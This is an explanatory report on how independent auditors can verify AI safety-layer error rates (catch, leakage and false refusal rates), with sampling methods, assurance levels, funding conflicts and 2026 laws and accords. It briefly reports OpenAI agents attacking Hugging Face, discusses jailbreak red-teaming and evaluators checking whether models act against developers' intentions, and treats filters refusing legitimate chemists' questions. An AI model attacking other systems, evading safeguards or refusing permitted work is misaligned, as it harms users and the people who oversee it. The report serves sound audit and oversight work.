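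According to Brundage and colleagues, outside organisations mostly measure things and rarely verify claims, partly because developers haven't made claims specific enough to verify. For example, a statement that safeguards are "robust" is too vague to audit.

An auditor of a safety layer can reasonably vouch for a rate measured on a stated configuration in a stated month, but the audit doesn't certify that the system is safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before its name change in February 2025, the AI Security Institute considered the science too young for outside tests to provide that kind of assurance.

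### Claims specific enough to check

The AI Security Institute's five recommended steps for evaluating safeguards are meant for developers, but each step should produce a document that an auditor can examine.

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns its usage rules into things the safeguards must do. A ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, together with the attackers the developer has in mind and its assumptions.
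2. **Set out a safeguards plan.** The developer lists the safeguards it will use and describes each one. It can hide commercially sensitive details from some readers.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-team results, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** The developer commits to testing again as new attacks appear.
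5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification, shows it to outsiders who can criticise it, and perhaps publishes a redacted version.

The institute's accompanying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a short template of concrete questions for the developer. A completed template would save an auditor weeks of asking for basic information. But the five steps don't set a passing score, so a developer could follow them all and still choose a very weak requirement.

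The auditor therefore needs criteria as well as claims. Brundage and colleagues would take them from regulations, international standards, good industry practice and the company's own commitments, but they acknowledge that no sufficiently detailed set is generally accepted yet. For the invented service, "let through at most 20% of harmful outputs" is specific enough for an auditor to determine whether the operator has failed it, whereas "prevent harmful outputs" is too vague.

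### The system that was tested

The auditor must first find out whether the operator measured the system its customers use. She needs a dated record of the model and classifier versions, the thresholds and the system prompt, and of whether the tests went through the app or the API. A different system prompt or a routine model update can change the error rates considerably, as the results for Claude Opus 5 and for Shire and Kim's probes showed.

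Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift. The causes can be ordinary, such as a relaxed threshold, a new tool or different routing for some users. Providers have also switched to compressed or weaker models under heavy load without telling evaluators, or updated a model during a test.

An auditor can check whether the public service matches the tested copy, without relying on the operator's word, by opening ordinary accounts, sending the same requests to both, and comparing the results. Requests that score close to the blocking threshold are the most informative. If the tested copy blocks 200 of 400 such requests and the public service blocks 120, the two systems almost certainly differ. With 400 ordinary requests, both would probably block none, so the test would not reveal the difference.

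### The policy and the test set

Next, the auditor checks that the operator fixed its definition of harm before the test. Bin Safi found that labelling decisions alone can change a rate a lot, so an operator who can adjust the policy afterwards could greatly improve the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which researchers write down their questions, measures and success criteria before they have results. The operator could give the auditor a dated copy of the policy before the first test. Labellers will still meet cases that nobody foresaw. If the operator rewords the policy to cover them, it can report the figures under both versions.

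The test requests should resemble the ones that matter in use. Harmful requests should cover what experts on each threat expect. Legitimate requests should include some from the people whom filters interrupt most, such as chemists, because a sample of everyday conversations would contain very few of these.

The requests should also be new to the system, since Young found that a filter can do far worse on new prompts than on public ones. The auditor can keep her test set secret and get the operator to promise not to read, store or train on it. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often won't promise to keep such data out of training. They suggest adding "canaries" to the set, distinctive items that can later show whether a model was trained on it.

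### From raw records to the published figure

The auditor then recalculates each rate from the original records, which should show the time, configuration, score, action and verdict for every exchange. This quickly exposes simple errors, such as the catch rate in Li and colleagues' medical study that didn't match the count beside it.

Missing records are harder to notice. A team may have abandoned a run after an early failure, or the grader may have declined to judge some answers, as the grader in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study did. The auditor should therefore ask how many tests the operator started and account for every one.

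If a filter blocks a request at the input, there is no answer to grade, so reviewers can judge only the question. An auditor allowed to switch the filters off can rerun the service's 600 blocked exchanges and read the answers. Some of the 400 catches may be requests that the model would have refused anyway, as Karne found with Gemma. These still count as catches for the whole layer, but the filter added no protection.

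In a blind regrading, new graders judge the outputs without knowing the first verdict. Suppose they review all 600 blocked exchanges and decide that 40 of the 400 first graded harmful were legitimate. Precision falls from 67% to 60%, and the false refusal rate rises from 0.020% to 0.024%. The catch rate falls only from 80% to 78%, so an operator who published only that figure would appear to have passed the regrading easily.

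A random sample of the exchanges that went through is a much weaker check. If the graders agree with the first verdict on all 300 exchanges in a sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the overall disagreement rate. But 1% of 999,400 exchanges is almost 10,000, about 100 times the number of harmful outputs the layer missed. The graders should therefore also look at everything the first grader called harmful or found difficult.

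An independent audit takes time, which outsiders often lack. Three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An auditor who uses AI agents to read a million records will also have to check the agents' work by judging some of the records without first seeing the agents' verdicts.

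### A red team with enough time

The AI Security Institute took over seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for one model, so a team that stopped after five would have reported none. An auditor can therefore conclude little from a clean red-team result without also knowing how long the team worked, how skilled its members were, what they could spend and what they earned for a success.

Outside assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and often only days, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the assessors have a fraction of the developer's computing budget. The AI Security Institute deals with tight schedules by testing in tiers:

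| Tier | Work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | automated tests | a few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | new attacks, manual work and some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of human users | several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier of tests leads to the next, heavier tier. This avoids a lot of heavy testing, but the institute doesn't know how often the light tests miss a problem that the heavier ones would have found. An auditor who relies on a light test should say so in her audit opinion.

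The auditor could also test the red team by having the operator secretly switch off one filter for part of the exercise. If the red team didn't notice, its failure to break the complete system would be weak evidence that the system is strong.

Testers need ordinary accounts to study account bans, because special treatment would distort the results. But they risk suspension or a lawsuit for breaking the terms of service. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours", which would protect people who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find.

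### When the opinion lapses

An audit opinion can become outdated within days. The AI Security Institute suggests retesting after significant changes to the system, such as a new search tool, longer conversation memory or an option for customers to train the model further. It also suggests retesting when outsiders discover a new way around the safeguards, even if the developer has changed nothing.

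Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. They propose reviewing things that change slowly, such as who can approve an exception, once or twice a year and monitoring filter settings continuously. There is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be to affect a certification.

Some triggers for a repeat audit can be numerical. The invented service blocks 600 exchanges in a million. If nothing changed, the count for the next million would rarely fall outside about 530 to 670 by chance. Real traffic varies more than this, since one persistent user can add dozens of blocks, so the operator would have to set the range from past months' counts. A count far outside that range would be a good reason to call the auditor back.

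### Finding what the filter missed

None of these checks will reveal the 100 harmful outputs among the 999,400 exchanges that went through. The auditor has to search for them, and this is the hardest part of her job.

Suppose she picks 20,000 of those exchanges at random and her reviewers find two harmful ones. Each exchange in the sample represents about 50 in the traffic, so the layer missed about 100. It caught 400, so the catch rate is about 400 ÷ 500, or 80%, as the operator claimed.

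However, a count of two is imprecise. Its exact 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, which corresponds to between 12 and 361 harmful outputs getting through and a catch rate between 53% and 97%. If another reviewer calls one of the two outputs harmless, the estimated catch rate rises to 89%. At a minute per exchange, one person would need more than eight working weeks to read the sample.

The auditor can do better by using the filter's scores, because many missed outputs probably scored just below the threshold. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed outputs are among the 5,000 highest-scoring exchanges that the filter let through, and the other 20 are scattered among the remaining 994,400. If she reads all 5,000, plus 15,000 picked at random from the rest, she will find the 80 and most likely none of the 20.

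| Exchanges reviewed | Harmful outputs found | Harmful outputs missed by the filter, 95% range | Catch rate, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 at random | 2 | 12 to 361 | 53% to 97% |
| 5,000 highest-scoring, 15,000 others at random | 80 and 0 | 80 to 325 | 55% to 83% |
| 200,000 at random | 20 | 61 to 154 | 72% to 87% |

With the same amount of reading, the range for the catch rate shrinks from 44 percentage points to 28. Almost all of the improvement comes from the upper end of the range falling. The auditor now knows that at least 80 harmful outputs got through, so she could refute an operator's claim of a 95% catch rate, which she couldn't do with the first sample.

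The lower end of the range barely changes, because finding no harmful exchanges in 15,000 low-scoring ones still allows for about 245 among the 994,400. To raise the lower end to 75%, she would have to read about 69,000 low-scoring exchanges and find none that were harmful.

She also has to scale up the two groups separately. If she pooled them, she would estimate from 80 harmful outputs in 20,000 that the filter had missed about 4,000, for a catch rate of 9%.

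The method depends on the filter giving fairly high scores to the exchanges it misses. It would work badly for a filter like the reasoning classifier that Chegini and colleagues tested, which appeared as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones. Ranking the exchanges with a different detector might help, because that detector is less likely to miss the same exchanges as the filter.

### Reading other people's conversations

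All but two of the conversations in the random sample are harmless. Concentrating on high scores makes the intrusion on users' privacy worse. Of the 5,000 highest-scoring exchanges, 4,920 are harmless, and many of these probably come from people asking about an overdose, an illness or an abusive partner, since those subjects tend to raise the score.

Removing names and account details helps protect users' privacy, although users often identify themselves in what they write. The reviewers could work at the operator's premises or on monitored devices, which Brundage and colleagues suggest for sensitive information in general. A model could also read all the exchanges first, so that reviewers read only the ones it flags. If the model recognises 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, reviewers would read about 10,000 exchanges, and the auditor would still need to check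 a sample of the rest to find out what the model missed.

The auditor can also write, say, 400 harmful requests and send them through ordinary accounts, mixed in with the live traffic. If the layer stops 340, its catch rate on these requests is 85%, with a 95% interval of 81% to 88%. This estimate is far more precise than the one from live traffic, and nobody has to read users' conversations. But it covers only the requests the auditor thought of, so she should report both figures.

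### How much access is enough?

An auditor with "black-box" access can only send requests and see the responses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. Both claims seem right for a safety layer. The auditor can count refusals, but she can't tell which part of the layer refused or how close a request's score came to the threshold. Without the scores, she can't focus her search on near misses or calculate how the error rates would change at a different threshold.

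Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months | several model versions through an API, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | differences between documents and actual practice |
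| AAL-2, moderate | months | some access to the system's internals, detailed safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | problems in areas the auditor didn't sample |
| AAL-3, high | several years | full access to models, training data and relevant decisions | several million dollars a year | very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | several million dollars a year | methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

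In their view, only the first level was achievable in January 2026. They recommend it as a minimum for all leading AI systems and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the first level, the auditor mostly trusts the company's statements. She could test the invented service's filters, but she would have to trust the operator's claim that customers get the same system. At the second level, she would verify that claim herself.

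The higher levels are mainly for detecting deliberate deception. Most errors that would distort a refusal rate probably come from carelessness or overly optimistic counting, so the second level would suit most safety layers. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons might justify a higher level.

### Who pays, and who chooses the auditor?

Outside assessors get most of their funding from philanthropy and the companies they assess. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, an assessor who wants another contract or access to the next model has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

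Anthropic has chosen the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside body that works inside the developer, and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that funding standards aren't settled and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

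Insurers, regulators or business customers could pay instead. An insurer loses money if an auditor underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit, though only of harms that the policy covers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that all the leading developers contribute to a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Developers would then no longer pay their own auditors directly. But the Forum's members are the developers, so somebody else should probably assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence on which works best.

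In financial auditing, no single client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. With so few leading AI developers, that limit may be hard to meet. Brundage and colleagues also want lead auditors to own no shares in the company and to wait before moving between auditing and working for the company.

A company that controls auditors' access can compromise an audit even when the funding creates no conflict of interest. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models from inside the company, mostly to find out whether the models act against their developer's intentions. OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that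 assessors can speak freely only with approved staff and can't read internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

An auditor of the invented service would also need candid conversations. An engineer might mention over lunch that the team relaxed a threshold for a week in September because of complaints, and the auditor might never find this in the documents she receives. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

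### Secrecy

Suppose the invented service's 80% is an average of 95% on fraud and 35% on one kind of poison. If the auditor publishes the breakdown, poisoners learn where to concentrate, but if she publishes only the average, outsiders can't discover the dangerous weakness.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators be open by default, sharing enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and for others to repeat it where feasible. Evaluators would still withhold hazardous datasets and insights into jailbreaks, according to the AI Security Institute's summary of the proposal. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Other auditors with the full report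 should be able to repeat the main steps.

The terms of redaction matter as much as the principle. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the conditions that Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

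Secrecy about a weakness in a safety layer should also have an end date. The auditor could give the operator a fixed time to repair the weakness, test the repair, and then publish the figures from before and after it. Attackers would gain little from a repaired weakness, and readers could check whether the auditor's summary was fair.

### The figures in an audit report

The table shows what an auditor could report for the invented service, using the random sample of 20,000 exchanges. The service's filter blocks anything with a score above 0.80. The last five rows come from the auditor's own tests. The "disputed" figures show the result if the 40 disputed blocks count as legitimate.

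| Figure | Count and denominator | Threshold | Date (2026) | Result and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 600 of 1,000,000 exchanges | 0.80 | 1–30 September | 0.06% (complete count) |
| Precision | 400 of 600 blocked exchanges | 0.80 | 1–30 September | 67% (complete count; 60% disputed) |
| False refusal rate | 200 of about 999,500 legitimate exchanges | 0.80 | 1–30 September | 0.020% (0.024% disputed) |
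| Catch rate, live traffic | 400 of about 500 harmful exchanges | 0.80 | 1–30 September | 80% (53% to 97%) |
| Leakage rate, live traffic | about 100 of about 500 harmful exchanges | 0.80 | 1–30 September | 20% (3% to 47%) |
| Base rate | about 500 of 1,000,000 exchanges | none | 1–30 September | 0.05% (0.04% to 0.08%) |
| Catch rate, planted requests | 340 of 400 harmful requests | 0.80 | 5–9 October | 85% (81% to 88%) |
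| False refusals, advanced chemistry | 25 of 500 legitimate questions | 0.80 | 5–9 October | 5% (3.3% to 7.3%) |
| Universal jailbreaks | 1 in 400 expert hours | 0.80 | 5–23 October | 1 per 400 hours (1 per 72 to 1 per 16,000) |
| Harmful answers that the grader recognised | 90 of 100 harmful answers | none | 12–16 October | 90% (82% to 95%) |
| Harmless answers that the grader wrongly flagged | 3 of 300 harmless answers | none | 12–16 October | 1% (0.2% to 2.9%) |

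The report should also name the exact configuration, the assurance level, who paid, and anything the auditor asked for and didn't get. Her opinion could then be two sentences long:

> In our opinion, the operator's false refusal rate of 0.02% for September 2026 is accurate for the system its customers used that month, with the filter threshold at 0.80. Our sample of live traffic is consistent with the claimed catch rate of 80% but can't confirm it, because the true rate could be anywhere from 53% to 97%. This opinion lapses if the operator changes the model, the filters, the threshold or the system prompt.

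## Which audits are carried out or required today?

No law yet requires AI developers to get an audit opinion like the one above. Illinois will come closest in 2028, when the largest developers must start hiring an outside auditor every year. Those auditors will check whether a company follows its safety rules, not how often its filters make mistakes. Until then, outside checks depend mostly on companies' promises, agreements with government testers and certificates that companies pay for.

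### Illinois

Illinois requires independent audits, while similar laws in California and New York do not, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

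The company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models.

The auditor can see all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company can make her read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are workable for reading a policy, but they could make it very slow to recalculate a catch rate from a million records. The Act also doesn't expressly give her a copy of the system to test with its filters on and off, although even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels includes such testing.

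The audit covers the section of the Act that requires a company to publish a safety framework and comply with it. That section does not set an error rate, and the company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. However, if a company's framework required its classifier to catch 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, the auditor would have to find out whether it did.

The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If a company advertised a catch rate of 95% for that classifier and the true rate was 60%, the auditor might have to report a violation, unless the company had made the claim reasonably and in good faith. A cautious company might respond by publishing fewer numbers.

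The audit will not cover most of what a safety layer does. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A filter would not normally create such a risk by letting through help with ordinary fraud or by refusing chemists' legitimate questions.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with the reasons for the redactions. State officials can request the report, but the Act guarantees them only a redacted version, so they might not learn a leakage rate that the company removed on grounds of public safety.

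Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. This improves on self-reporting. But a yearly audit may be too slow for products that change every few months, and Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

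### California and New York

California has made rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks.

Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so two recognised organisations could measure the same safety layer with different definitions of harm and report very different leakage rates. The agency will consider existing standards when it sets the criteria, which may reduce these differences. Each organisation must send the state a yearly report on its methods, but the law doesn't require it to send the results of its assessments.

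A company can pay the organisation that assesses it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This may give companies a reason to get audited, but also to prefer an auditor who is likely to give a favourable result.

The second law sets up a public register of auditors. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of a filter's catch rate done for a sales brochure probably wouldn't count as such an audit.

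According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, registered auditors must give the company a signed report that includes the scope, results and supporting documentation, and must keep the report for at least ten years. An auditor who did measure a leakage rate would therefore have to keep the evidence, so her work could be checked later.

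The bill's rules on auditors changing jobs became weaker as it went through the legislature. An earlier version would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company until 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a job offer the following month still has a reason to be lenient.

California may soon go further. On 18 September, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up some of this work by about a year. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which reads much like a press release, reports the recommendations that followed in November. Under these proposals, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The standards could include a maximum leakage rate.

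California also has an older law on advanced models, in force since the start of 2026, that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to *United States*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Neither law requires an outsider to check the developer's error rates.

### The European Union's AI Act

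Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attack, but each developer decides how much leakage is acceptable and has to justify that decision.

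The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act, or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access to the model through an API or to its source code, which would be enough to measure both leakage and false refusals. But the Act does not require the Commission to test every model, and it sets no maximum for either kind of error.

### The White House accord

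In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and doesn't carry the force of law.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, works with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and makes a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed. This outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".

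That wording could allow a very weak safety layer to pass. If a company intends its filter to catch 60% of harmful requests and it does, the filter is operating as intended. An auditor could reasonably object that the target is too low, but the accord gives no figure to compare it with. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so the six companies' results may not be comparable.

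On 3 December, the companies and the White House agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. They could use that month to ask the companies for claims specific enough to check.

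Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, who should see much more than ordinary outside testers do, on terms each company negotiates. But the four organisations at OpenAI will mainly study whether models act against their developer's intentions, so they may not measure a filter's false refusal rate.

Congress could require such arrangements. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, of the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. In a September paper, she and her co-authors also warned that the industry could capture its assessors, and that a focus on catastrophes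 may miss harm to civil rights.

Her point about behaviour applies even if an audit is accurate. Suppose an auditor finds that a filter lets through 40% of harmful outputs. Under the Illinois law, the auditor can recommend ways for the company to improve its compliance, and under the accord, a board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem. Neither arrangement sets a rate above which the company has to withdraw the product.

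### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before and after release under voluntary agreements with developers. Developers don't pay the staff of either body, which removes one conflict of interest. But both bodies rely on developers for access, and neither can stop a release.

Testers can get very good access. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given testers from both bodies protected and unprotected versions of its systems, internal documents, and the scores its classifiers assigned during attacks, which testers with black-box access don't see.

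These tests mostly look for weaknesses that the developer can repair. OpenAI reported in the same month that the US centre had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The repairs probably helped users more than a precise leakage rate would have. But the tests produce findings about particular attacks, or times such as the British institute's seven expert hours, and they don't measure how often the system will refuse a chemist's requests.

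An executive order of June 2026 may give the US government earlier access to more models. It creates a voluntary scheme in which the National Security Agency has a central role, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

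Thirty days would be enough for one full round of the British institute's most intensive testing, which takes several weeks, but would leave little time to test any fixes. The scheme is also mainly for cybersecurity. A government could use the time to learn how dangerous a model is without its safeguards and never measure how well the safeguards work.

### Benchmarks and certificates

Private bodies are more willing to publish rates. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include large technology companies, runs the AILuminate benchmark. The first full version, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of harm. MLCommons keeps about 12,000 of its test prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Evaluator models judge the answers, and each system gets a grade from "poor" to "excellent".

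A system gets the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the benchmark's rules, which allows about 12 bad answers in 12,000. This requires an extremely accurate grader. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless answers, a perfect system would appear to have 24 bad ones and miss the top grade.

AILuminate's lower grades depend on how a system compares with a reference system built from open models. This helps buyers compare products, but a grade of "good" doesn't give an absolute leakage rate. AILuminate counts refusals as safe, so a system that refused every request would get the top grade.

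The nonprofit FAR.AI proposed its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard in July 2026. The standard doesn't bind any developer, but FAR.AI can test a company's public product without an invitation, as it did for the leaderboard.

Companies that sell AI agents can also pay to be certified under AIUC-1, a standard from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in 2025. Outside auditors examine the seller's controls, and the standard requires regular adversarial tests, so certification is more relevant to a safety layer than a review of written policies alone.

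The company behind the standard also sells insurance for AI agents, so it earns more when more businesses want certificates and insurance. Insuring agents gives it a reason to be strict, because it may have to pay when a certified agent causes damage. But it would lose sales if few customers could meet the standard, and companies that sell agents want a certificate that helps them close deals quickly. A buyer should therefore ask for the test results behind the certificate, including how many attacks succeeded and how many legitimate tasks the agent refused.

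### The precedent of online platforms

Social media companies have run automated filters on a huge scale for years, so their audits are the nearest precedent. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, goes further on error rates than any of the AI laws above. Article 15 requires all but small online platforms to report on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, very large platforms must report these indicators for each official EU language. A Danish user could therefore find out whether a filter works worse in Danish, which isn't possible with Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 because it gives only a single rate.

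The Act itself doesn't define an error, and the choice of definition can change the reported error rate a lot. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are mistakes. If users successfully appeal only 20 of those mistakes, a platform that counts successful appeals will report an error rate of 2% instead of 10%. Neither figure includes the harmful posts that the filter missed.

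Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors can demand all relevant data and enter the company's premises. They can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and no firm can audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. These access rights and independence rules are stronger than those in the Illinois law.

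The audits also cover the reporting duties, so an auditor must consider whether a platform has published its accuracy figures properly. But she checks dozens of other duties in the same audit, from handling complaints to labelling advertisements. A favourable opinion on reporting doesn't necessarily mean she measured the filter's mistakes herself on a new sample of posts.

In the first round of reports, published in late 2024, some auditors understandably declined to give an opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports left some of the most disputed questions unanswered. Critics objected that auditors often judged a platform against benchmarks that the platform had supplied.

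Meta hired the accounting firm EY to assess the metrics in its report on how it enforced its content rules in the last quarter of 2021. In May 2022, Meta announced that EY had found the metrics fairly stated and Meta's internal controls effective. This is the closest anyone has come to auditing the published performance figures of a large automated filter, though Meta chose the auditor and the metrics.

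The metrics did not include a catch rate. One of them, the proactive rate, is the share of removed content that Meta found before a user reported it. Suppose a platform removes 400 harmful posts, 380 of which it found before users reported them, and leaves another 9,600 online. Its proactive rate is 95%, but its catch rate is 4%.

In early 2021, Meta reported a proactive rate of about 97% for hate speech. The Wall Street Journal later reported an internal estimate from the same period that automated systems removed posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of hate speech views. Meta objected that it also reduces harm in other ways, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people. Both figures could be accurate, and an auditor who confirmed only the first would have told the public very little about how much hate speech got through.

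Meta's prevalence measure is more informative. It is the share of all content views that are of rule-breaking content, which Meta estimates by having people label a random sample. For the invented AI service, the equivalent would be the 100 harmful outputs among the 999,400 exchanges that went through, or 0.01%. But prevalence also depends on how much harmful content people post, so it can fall when they post less, even if the filter has got worse.

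### Does anyone audit the error rates?

None of the AI schemes described here requires an independent auditor to verify a safety layer's catch rate, leakage rate or false refusal rate. Some testers measure how often attacks succeed, and if a company states a rate in its own framework, an Illinois auditor may have to check it. The Digital Services Act comes closest to a general requirement to verify these rates, but it was written for platforms that host other people's posts.

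| Scheme | Who checks | What they may see | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | auditor hired by the developer | all materials reasonably needed, under the developer's security rules | none required; a rate in the framework would need checking |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | recognised or registered auditors, if a company hires one | mostly a matter for the company and auditor to agree | none required; recognised organisations propose their own metrics |
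| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | no independent auditor | not applicable | none verified |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can investigate | the model, through an API or other technical access | no maximum set |
| White House accord | outside auditor or evaluator chosen by the company | not specified | none named |
| Embedded evaluators | outside bodies chosen by Anthropic and OpenAI | internal access on negotiated terms | not the main subject |
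| UK and US government testing | government staff | whatever the developer agrees to, sometimes including classifier scores | attack results and expert hours; no general duty to verify rates |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard and proposed standard | FAR.AI, for the leaderboard | public APIs | measures attack success and cost |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | answers to its test prompts | grades the share of harmful answers; ignores false refusals |
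| AIUC-1 | outside auditors and testers | the seller's controls and the agent | includes attack tests; buyers should ask for the rates |
| EU Digital Services Act | auditor hired by the platform | all relevant data and premises | platforms must publish accuracy and error figures; auditors check compliance |
| EY's assessment of Meta, 2022 | EY, hired by Meta | Meta's metrics and internal controls | verified Meta's chosen metrics, which had no catch rate |
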